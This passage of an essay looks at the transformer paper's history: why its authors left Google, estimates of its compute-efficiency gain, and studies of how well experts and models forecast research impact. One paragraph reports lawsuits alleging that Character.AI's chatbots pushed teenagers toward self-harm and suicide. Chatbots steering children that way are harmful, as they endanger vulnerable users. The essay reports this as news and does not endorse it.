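Shazeer called leaving "a difficult decision" but did not say why he left. None of the possible reasons has much to do with 2017. Axios pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both about to go public, which could make their staff far richer than a job at an established company would. A month later, in *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), it described unhappiness inside Google, partly over a deal with the Pentagon, though there is no sign that this bothered Shazeer. Long also mentions friction between Shazeer and some colleagues over his political posts.

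Altman welcomed Shazeer by saying he had wanted to work with him "since the very beginning of OpenAI" and that it "only took 10 years". If Altman remembered correctly, he already wanted to work with Shazeer in 2016, before the transformer existed, so the remark is not evidence that OpenAI noticed the paper early.

Character.AI did badly after its founders left. Families sued it, alleging that its chatbots had pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, and it settled several of the cases in 2026. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October that year, as it told its users in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026) cites court filings that put Character.AI's assets and debts at $50–100 million each.

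Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for its platform, brand and AI models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The sale still needed a judge's approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

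It also faced opposition from 42 state attorneys general. They claimed that the company held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid.

This makes Google's side of the 2021 argument look better than it did when ChatGPT came out. Google was right that chatbots could do serious harm, and a company that released one with a large teenage audience ended up in court. However, Google's researchers had worried mostly about offensive and false statements, while the worst allegations against Character.AI concern emotional and sexual relationships between children and invented characters. Shazeer was also right that the public wanted to talk to chatbots,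 and Google could have released a duller one for adults and avoided much of this trouble.

### What the timing suggests

Only one of the eight authors, Gomez, left in 2018 or 2019. Five left in or around 2021, when GPT-3 had recently shown what a large transformer could do and investors were putting large sums into start-ups. This timing suggests that most of them did not leave because Google ignored the transformer in 2017. By July 2023, the companies they founded were worth about $4.1 billion together, according to a tally in the Bloomberg column that also counted the price of cryptocurrency.

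Frustration over products also fits the timing, since by 2021 it was obvious that Google had good chatbots and wasn't going to release them soon. But there is direct evidence of this motive only for Shazeer. For Uszkoreit, Vaswani and Parmar, the funding boom is enough to explain the timing, and it may explain most of it even for people who were annoyed with Google.

The timing doesn't completely rule out neglect. Someone who felt overlooked in 2017 might have waited years for a good offer, and several authors told Levy that senior managers took little interest in their project. But it would be odd for five people to put up with serious neglect for four years when any of them could easily have found another job.

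It would help to know how many researchers left Google Brain in an ordinary year, but no such figure seems to be public. A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Set aside Polosukhin, who was already leaving, and Gomez, who was an intern. If each of the other six had a 10% chance of leaving every year, the chance that all six would be gone after six years is

(1 − 0.9^6)^6 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. With a 25% chance of leaving every year, it rises to about 31%. The complete exodus is therefore remarkable if Google Brain normally kept its people for a decade, and fairly ordinary if they normally stayed for about four years.

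Even a result of 1% would not show that Google had mistreated the authors. The calculation treats the departures as independent, but Vaswani and Parmar went to the same two start-ups. By 2021 the authors also had much better offers than most of their colleagues because they had written one of the most important papers in the field, so they were more likely to leave even if they were all happy at Google.

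### Losing the people and losing the idea

Google published the transformer design in June 2017, when all but one of the eight authors still worked there, so it didn't lose the design through their departures, as is often suggested. The departures also can't explain how OpenAI got ahead in 2020, because none of the eight worked at OpenAI when it published its first three GPT models, and six were still at Google when GPT-3 came out.

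Losing them did not stop Google from building large models either. When Google announced PaLM in April 2022, Jones was the only one of the eight still at the company. Some of the work behind PaLM was done before the others left, but hundreds of people at Google knew how to train a transformer by then.

Losing experienced people hurts a company in other ways. According to Axios, the most sought-after researchers bring more than technical knowledge, which others can read in papers. They also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other good researchers. Google evidently agreed, because in 2024 it paid a large sum for a man whose most famous idea it had already patented. OpenAI had been training transformers for eight years when it hired him, so it presumably wanted his opinion on what to build next.

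## Later measurements of how much the transformer improved efficiency

In 2020, researchers began to measure whether the transformer's advantage grew with larger training runs, which the experiments of 2018 couldn't show. Researchers later tried to express the transformer's savings in training compute as a single factor. Their estimates range from about 7 to several hundred. Much of that spread comes from differences in the architectures they compared it with, the tasks they used and the scale of the training runs.

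### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the ratio between the training compute that two designs need to perform equally well:

gain = C_old / C_new

If an LSTM needs 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to reach a certain score and a transformer needs 10^17, the transformer's gain is 8.

Researchers normally score a language model by its loss, which is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. Lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10. Loss falls so slowly as compute increases that lowering it by a few per cent can take several times the compute.

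Efficiency gains measured in FLOPs reflect the amount of arithmetic but not the time it takes, so they leave out how much better the transformer used GPUs. They therefore tend to understate the transformer's value to a laboratory that paid for its GPUs by the hour.

### Early and late tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers at OpenAI with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the vectors for the vocabulary. They found that the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

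L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. This relationship held over a millionfold range of model sizes. Loss also fell steadily with more data and more compute, while the network's depth and width made little difference at a given size. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect GPT-3 to predict text better than its smaller models.

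The team also trained LSTMs on the same web text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of each passage as well as transformers of the same size did, but they predicted the later tokens less accurately.

That result explains why the 2018 comparisons were close. Translation models mostly handled single sentences, which are too short for an LSTM to fall far behind. The result also supports Vaswani and colleagues' path-length argument better than anything in their own paper does, although a short path isn't the only possible reason a transformer makes better use of distant words.

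Kaplan and colleagues compared the two designs by number of parameters and didn't calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Both use each weight about once per token, so a comparison by compute would probably have looked similar.

### A statistical fit to published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, worked mostly from results that other people had published. They collected test scores, sizes, amounts of training data and dates for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Of these, 103 were transformers and 127 were something else, mainly recurrent networks. They then fitted an equation of this form:

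L = k × (A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β)

N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, adjusted upwards each year because researchers keep learning to use both better. The factor k is 1 for most designs and can be lower for transformers. In the fit, the transformer's loss was 4.6% lower than that of a non-transformer model with the same resources in the same year.

That is equivalent to a median 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. By the same fit, all algorithmic progress over nine years was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase. Because these gains multiply, they are compared on a logarithmic scale. The transformer accounts for about a fifth of the total on that scale, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

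This is the only one of these estimates based on models from many laboratories, but the method could easily miss part of the gain. Nearly all transformers are newer than nearly all LSTMs, so the yearly adjustment may count some of the transformer's gain as general progress. The fit also did not control for context length, and many of the test results may come from contexts too short to favour the transformer.

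The constant factor k is a bigger problem because using it means assuming that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size. The estimated gain is therefore nearly constant, at 6.6 times for a budget of 10^22 FLOPs and 7.2 times for a budget a thousand times larger. Ho and colleagues also tried equations whose exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out results about as well, so the data couldn't show whether newer designs scale better.

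The estimate may also be too high. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill pointed out that researchers don't choose the size of their data sets at random. If that choice is correlated with the quality of their algorithms, a fit like this one misjudges the value of extra data. Whitfill's first rough estimate was that such studies overstate the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. The conversion from 4.6% to 7.2 times depends on the same fitted exponents, so it may be inflated too.

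### Gains that grow with compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divided new algorithms into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which do little for small models or even harm them but become useful as compute grows. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its efficiency gain at 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOPs.

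Their experiments don't test that claim, because every model they trained was a transformer. They tried several modifications at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others, had a gain of 0.5 (harmful) in the smaller model and 0.96 (roughly neutral) in the larger one. However, the combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent improvements fell from 3.5 to 1.8. Two sizes so close together are not enough to classify the modifications with confidence.

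Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues published the missing experiment in November 2025, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and later revised it. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text at more than ten sizes each and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained a "retro" transformer without four refinements that became standard after 2017. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs.

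No model can reduce the loss to zero, because text is not perfectly predictable. Gundlach and colleagues put the lowest achievable loss at 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to get within 3.4 of that floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Both results are for very small models, and the transformer's advantage almost quadrupled between them.

They then extended the trend to larger compute budgets and estimated a gain of about 77 times at 2017 levels. Based on their trend line for notable models, they put the 2017 level at roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, close to what the base translation transformer used.

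For 2023, they took a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM, made up of three parts:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |

The second row covers the correction of a mistake by Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised spending most extra compute on larger models. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that training data should grow as fast as model size. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the total efficiency gain, while Ho and colleagues had estimated a fifth.

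The refinements made since 2017 improved the transformer's efficiency surprisingly little, at least in small models. Four refinements separate the modern transformer from the retro one. Their gains when tested one at a time multiply to a factor of 3.55, but together they improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. This measures only how efficiently a model learns to predict text, and some of the refinements mainly make large models easier to train.

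If the gain grows with compute, it also changes how to interpret the steady progress that Ho and colleagues found. Training budgets for notable models rose about fourfold every year, so an unchanged transformer would have pulled further ahead of the LSTM each year. Anyone measuring progress against the LSTM would have recorded this as a stream of new ideas. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the gain of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year as budgets rise, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays twofold.

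### How a small lead becomes a large one

Gundlach and colleagues published the lines they fitted, so one can work through the arithmetic. With C as training compute in FLOPs, the loss above the floor is

retro transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on how much compute each model needs. Ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's remaining loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. To get the same 19% cut, an LSTM needs about 21 times as much compute (10^(0.089/0.067)), so the transformer's efficiency gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in its compute.

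Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

gain ≈ 7.7 × 10^−5 × C^0.328

where C is now the transformer's compute. The table applies this to five budgets.

| Compute | Transformer's loss above the floor | LSTM's, with the same compute | Compute for the LSTM to catch up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.46 | 3.92 | 6.5 × 10^15 | 6.5 |
| 10^17 | 2.30 | 2.88 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 29 |
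| 10^19 | 1.53 | 2.12 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130 |
| 10^21 | 1.01 | 1.56 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 600 |
| 10^23 | 0.67 | 1.14 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2,700 |

When both designs are trained with equal compute, the transformer's loss is about half a point lower in every row. That lead is useful but unremarkable, and it stays much the same as the scale increases a hundred-million-fold. Over that range, the compute the other design needs to match the transformer rises from 6.5 times what the transformer uses to 2,700 times.

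The last row is slightly below GPT-3's scale. If the trends continued to that scale, an LSTM of the same quality would have needed about a hundred times as much compute as Google used for PaLM in 2022, which would have made it practically impossible to build.

The gain also depends on which model's compute budget is held fixed. The table gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer, which seems to be how Gundlach and colleagues got 77 and 352. If we start instead from an LSTM trained with 10^23 FLOPs, the same two lines imply that a transformer could match it with about 390 times less compute. Starting from a transformer trained with 10^23 FLOPs gives a larger ratio, also correct, because the model to be matched is better.

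### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, less than half as many as the 2017 base model. Judging by the model sizes and the amount of text, the biggest runs used a little over 10^17 FLOPs. The estimate for 2023 therefore extrapolates the lines to about a hundred thousand times more compute. Extrapolating from small models is risky, since later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' bad advice about data partly to their use of models that were too small.

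The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had a single layer, which is unusual for a large model, though a two-layer version did worse at every size tested. The biggest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, but about 19 million of them were in the vocabulary vectors, which left little more than a million for the recurrent layer. The biggest transformer had more than half of its parameters outside the vocabulary vectors.

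Training also used an old resource-saving technique that limits an LSTM to learning from connections over 32 tokens at a time. But the sequences were only 128 tokens long, which should have helped the LSTM if Kaplan and colleagues were right about early tokens.

The comparison may also depend on how well the LSTMs were tuned. The standard LSTM recipe recommended dropout, but switching it off lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, a drop about as large as the transformer's whole lead in the table above. Gundlach and colleagues made this change, but they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs and accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

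This matters because the result is extremely sensitive to the exponents. When the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they kept the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times.

The estimates also changed when the team revised the paper. Forethought's August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an earlier version in which the gain was about 6 times at 10^15 FLOPs, 28 times at 10^17 and 91 times at 2017 compute levels, all close to the current figures. That version also put total progress from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400 times, or only 155 times for someone whose compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOPs.

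Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues may even understate how much progress depends on scale. They assumed that mixture of experts improves efficiency by a constant factor of 2, but two other studies estimate that the gain grows with compute, reaching 7 times in one study and 20 times in the other at large amounts of compute. If those studies are right, the total efficiency gain is larger and the transformer's share of it is smaller.

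The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The gap grew within the range the team measured. Droppo and Elibol had also found in 2021 that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech. Some other studies, including one by Hestness and colleagues in 2017, had found that changing the architecture hardly alters the exponent, so the question remains open. A gain of tens of times at the scale of 2017 is a reasonable estimate, but the 352-fold gain for 2023 is closer to an educated guess.

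### Where the figure of 60 comes from

Gundlach and colleagues describe their estimate of a 77-fold gain as slightly larger than earlier estimates, and say that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer. However, Ho and colleagues' own estimate is a 7.2-fold gain.

The 60 almost certainly comes from an example in the same part of their paper, a 2020 calculation by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system on English to French with 61 times less compute. That figure covers three years of progress in translation, including Bahdanau and colleagues' attention mechanism, so it can't be the gain from replacing the LSTMs of 2017.

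Sanderson and colleagues' figure of 20 to 50 times has a similar problem. They based it on the training compute reported in the 2017 paper, but both ends of the range compare the transformer with Facebook's ConvS2S ensemble, not with an LSTM. The figure also exaggerates the saving because it counts the compute used to train every model in the ensemble. They describe the lower figure as English to French, although they used the ensemble's compute for English to German.

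| Gain | What the transformer replaced | Task | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | other language models, mostly recurrent | predicting text | fit to published results |
| 20–50 | a convolutional ensemble | translation | costs in the 2017 paper |
| 61 | a translation system from 2014 | translation | calculation by Hernandez and Brown |
| 77 | a one-layer LSTM | predicting text | extrapolation from small runs |

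The last three figures measure different things, so they don't confirm one another, though they appear to. Only the first and last figures are about language models, and they differ by a factor of ten. They are less contradictory than they seem, because the 7.2 comes from an equation that barely allowed the gain to grow, and the upper limit of that estimate, 45.7, is not far below 77.

### Modern recurrent networks

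All these estimates compare the transformer with older designs. Researchers have since built recurrent networks that can train on a whole text in parallel, and some match the transformer at predicting text.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM, in 672 training runs. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, is a co-author. The runs used up to 7 billion parameters and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, several hundred thousand times the compute of Gundlach's largest runs. Given the same compute, xLSTM had lower loss than the transformer across almost the whole range.

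The researchers suggest that the result comes from the compute attention needs, which is large for the 8,192-token sequences they used in training. The xLSTM needs less compute to connect tokens, so it can have more parameters for the same total compute. With the best balance of size and data, both designs reached about the same loss at the same size.

Three of the five authors, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. The team measured only the loss, not how well the models perform tasks, and compared xLSTM with ordinary transformers rather than mixture-of-experts models. Still, their results make it hard to believe that recurrence by itself makes a network scale badly.

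*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple, 2025) stayed closer to the original LSTM. Its method treats all of an LSTM's states as unknowns in one large system of equations, rather than computing them in order. It starts with a guess for every state, measures how far each guess is from the value implied by the previous state, and corrects them all in parallel. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step version.

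This let them train recurrent networks with about 7 billion parameters. The adapted LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a newer recurrent design. Results on practical tests were more mixed, and the transformer did better than the LSTM at identifying what a pronoun refers to.

To make the method practical to run, Danieli and colleagues simplified the LSTM so that each number in its memory depends directly only on its own past value. They also put it inside a transformer in place of attention. Domhan found in 2018 that the transformer's supporting parts help recurrent networks a great deal, and this looks like the same effect at a much larger scale.

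Unmodified LSTMs are still well behind. *M²RNN* (2026) attributes this mainly to the size of their memory. An LSTM stores what it has read as a single list of numbers, and making that list ten times longer takes about a hundred times as many weights. Newer recurrent designs store a table of numbers instead, without needing more weights. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. This would explain why Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs did well at the start of a passage and then fell behind.

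The transformer may therefore have no advantage in loss per FLOP over the best recurrent networks of 2025, but those networks did not exist in 2017. Martin and Cundy had just shown how to train simpler recurrent networks in parallel. It took years of further work, much of it borrowing from the transformer, to build a recurrent language model that could compete at billions of parameters.

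## How well reviewers and forecasters predict the impact of research

It is fair to fault people for missing the transformer's importance in 2017 only if experts can usually tell which research will matter. Several studies have tested whether they can, and experts generally did worse than one might hope.

The studies below don't all measure the same thing. A result may hold up when other people repeat the experiment, a paper may collect many citations, and an idea may make AI systems more capable. The transformer did all three, but one often happens without the others. A survey article can collect thousands of citations without improving any system. DeepL never published the design of its 2017 network, so the network could collect no citations even though it improved translation. None of the studies asked anyone to forecast whether a result would replicate. Other groups replicated the transformer's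 results within about a year by training their own.

### Two committees for the same papers

The conference that accepted the transformer paper has tested its reviewing twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and had two committees judge each one independently. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

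| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The third row shows how often the two committees would disagree if both accepted papers at random. If each accepts a share p, they disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the papers, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. Real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers, and the 2021 figure falls to 16% if cases that a committee had marked as borderline don't count as disagreements.

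The 2017 conference fell between these two experiments, so its reviewing was probably about as consistent. *The Review Lottery* (2026) found similar noise in nine years of review data from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Its simulation of two committees produced almost exactly the 2021 figure.

The committees agreed least when they chose which papers to highlight. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or shorter spotlight presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The other committee rejected outright 26 of the 51 papers that at least one committee wanted to highlight. The organisers' decision in 2017 to give the transformer paper a poster and not a talk is therefore very weak evidence about how good the paper looked.

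Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a review score reflects the paper. They split the score that reviewer j gives to paper i into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here f_i is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, b_j is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε_ij is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After the chairs corrected for reviewers' generosity, half of the remaining variation was personal opinion.

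### Review scores and citations

Agreement between two committees doesn't show that either is right, so Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

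The figure for accepted papers slightly understates the reviewers' ability, because those papers had all scored well and any correlation shrinks when only high scores are included. Reviewers could recognise weak papers to some extent, but they could hardly tell good papers from historic ones, which is the distinction that matters for a paper like the transformer paper.

The 2014 reviewers also answered a separate question about whether the work could have a major impact or was incremental. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, accounting for less than 3% of the variation. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use and cite.

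Authors may predict the impact of their own papers better than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked people who had submitted several papers to the 2023 ICML conference to rank their own work, and then counted citations over 16 months. Among accepted papers, the authors' favourites averaged 27 citations and their least favourites 14. When the same authors' papers were ranked by final review score, the highest-scoring averaged 26 and the lowest-scoring 18, a difference that could have been due to chance. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but reviewers gave it 5 out of 10 and it was accepted only as a poster.

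The authors' rankings were also better than the review scores at identifying the most cited papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were an author's favourite, while 14 had the best initial review scores among an author's submissions. Su and colleagues found that the result held after they adjusted for self-citation and early posting online, which authors can use to promote their favourites. In a survey at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, however, co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

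Only about 4% of the authors' favourite papers passed 100 citations in those 16 months, and even 100 citations is very few compared with the transformer paper's total. Someone who predicted a major impact for every paper its authors were excited about would nearly always have been wrong.

### What researchers expected in 2016

Citations show what other researchers used, not what AI systems could do. The best source from the period on expectations about capabilities is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). They surveyed the 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, and 352 responded. The researchers answered in May and June 2016, a year before the transformer paper, and the results came out in May 2017, just before it.

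The survey asked when various tasks would become feasible for AI, and a few dozen people answered for each task. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, later judged which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table gives the year by which respondents thought AI had a 50% chance of achieving each task.

| Task | Median forecast | Achieved by February 2023? |
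|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | no |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft 2 | 2022 | no |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | yes |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | no |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | yes |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | no |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | yes |
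| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | no |

The translation forecast was good. The survey's standard was high because it covered most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Arabic. Today's best models almost certainly meet it, so the forecast was off by two or three years at most.

The date forecast for essays was probably about three years too late. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after Levermore's article, and had finished training it the previous summer. The bestseller forecast is harder to judge, because a book's sales depend on much more than its text.

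Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the surveyed researchers' forecasts across all 32 tasks. The score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. Progress had been faster than they forecast in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

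Respondents to this survey estimated when AI would be able to do things, but were not asked which ideas would make that possible. A researcher with typical views in 2017 could therefore admire the transformer's translation results without changing any of these dates, because they already expected translation to keep improving.

The longer-range forecasts are much less reliable. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the survey asked others a logically similar question, about automating every occupation, the 50% point was 122 years away. Large transformers didn't change the long-range view much at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, after BERT and GPT-2, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. That is within about a year of the 2016 answer, although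 they expected several nearer milestones sooner than before.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, studied a task closer to the one a reader of a new paper faces. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for bypassing a chatbot's safety training, removed the results, and asked which idea had performed better on most of the benchmarks.

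Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs of ideas, with five people on each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Counting only the best performer on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raised accuracy to just 60%. The experts seem to have been too impressed by mathematically complicated ideas that didn't work.

The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full test of 1,585 pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored near chance too. At least one idea in every test pair was newer than the model's training data, so the model could not have memorized the answer.

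The system got 29 answers right and the experts got 22, but this is weak evidence about who predicts better, because the sample is small and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The team also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each of which other researchers had spent about 100 hours implementing. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The 77% is the solid result, and it shows that the descriptions contained clues to which idea would win that the experts weren't finding. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports this, since small models trained on past leaderboard results did as well as much larger ones.

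Wen and colleagues measured whether an idea beats a rival on a few benchmarks, mostly using results from the paper that proposed it. They didn't test whether the results would replicate, and they counted an idea that narrowly wins the same as one that changes the field. For the transformer, benchmark performance was the easy part to judge, because the paper already included its translation scores.

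In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured agreement with experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. They estimated that experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, after a discussion stage and after dropping the less confident judgements. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Neither figure measures whether the preferred proposals would have worked.

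*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by language models with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models reached 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. They often found the right topics but rarely the particular approach. This measures how well a model anticipates where a research community will go, even if that direction is wrong. *PreScience* (2026) found that models predicted a paper's contribution about equally well whether or not it later became highly cited, which suggests that anticipating a paper and recognising its importance are separate skills.

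### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came closest to measuring whether someone's judgement makes AI systems better. They gave people and language models eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The participant described experiments, a separate AI agent coded and ran them, and the participant decided what to try next. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

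Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared models with the best human attempt on each problem. The score works like the compute-equivalent gain used for the transformer, so a model that matches the best human result with half the compute scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' score had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

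In a side experiment, models predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Assuming that nothing would change gave an error of 0.61, and random variation in training made it impossible to get below about 0.21. The best models' error was halfway between the two. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that such predictions improve a good deal when a model can draw on the results of earlier experiments, and that this can help more than switching models.

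In 2026, AI can judge small experiments about as well as good researchers, or better. But every TasteVal participant was told which problem to solve and nearly always had a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the scores of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few problems this could be chance. People who read the transformer paper in 2017 had no score that measured its importance.

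TasteVal also found no attempt, by a person or a model, that used a truly new component. Most of the better attempts combined or adapted known methods. The most enthusiastic reviewer of the Transformer paper similarly described it as a skilful combination of familiar techniques, so the lack of new components is less of a limitation than it sounds.

The test's small scale is a bigger problem. Forty hours on an H100 is roughly enough to train the big translation transformer of 2017. If the transformer's efficiency gain does grow with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a test of this size would have shown that the architecture was a good idea but would not have revealed most of its value.

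### Models without hindsight

A modern language model can't give a useful forecast of the 2017 paper's importance, because its training data covers what followed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) calls this problem lookahead bias, where apparent predictions come from memorised outcomes. Telling the model to answer as if it were 2017 doesn't reliably help, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

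A cleaner method is to train a model only on text from before the date in question. The 1913 paper did this with a 7-billion-parameter model. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, who had led the work on GPT-1, released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931 (Willison 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The team measured how improbable descriptions of events were under the model, and found that they were more improbable for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. *Introducing talkie* also proposes testing whether such a model could come up with inventions absent from its training text, such as the helicopter or Turing's theoretical computer.

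Nobody seems to have published a test like this for ideas in machine learning. It should be feasible for 2017, since there is far more digital text from before that June than from before 1931. One could train a model on that text, show it the transformer paper alongside ConvS2S and a few hundred others from the same year, and ask it to rank them by expected impact. Ranking the transformer paper highly would prove little by itself, so the ranking would have to be accurate across many papers, including those that excited people but had little later influence.

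## What a careful reviewer could have concluded at each date

Experts are poor at predicting which papers will matter, but that doesn't show whether the evidence was available at the time. One way to find out is to imagine a careful reviewer who has read everything public by a certain date and knows nothing that came later. The reviewer has to judge how much the transformer will improve what AI systems can do with an affordable amount of compute. The best-supported answer changed a great deal between June 2017 and mid-2020.

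### June 2017: the paper alone

From the paper alone, the reviewer could have concluded that the transformer beat earlier single models at English-to-German translation with roughly three to seven times less training compute. The reviewer could also have concluded that it would probably do well on other tasks that turn one sequence into another, though the paper tested only one, parsing, and that larger models had become more practical because training no longer had to go through each sentence word by word.

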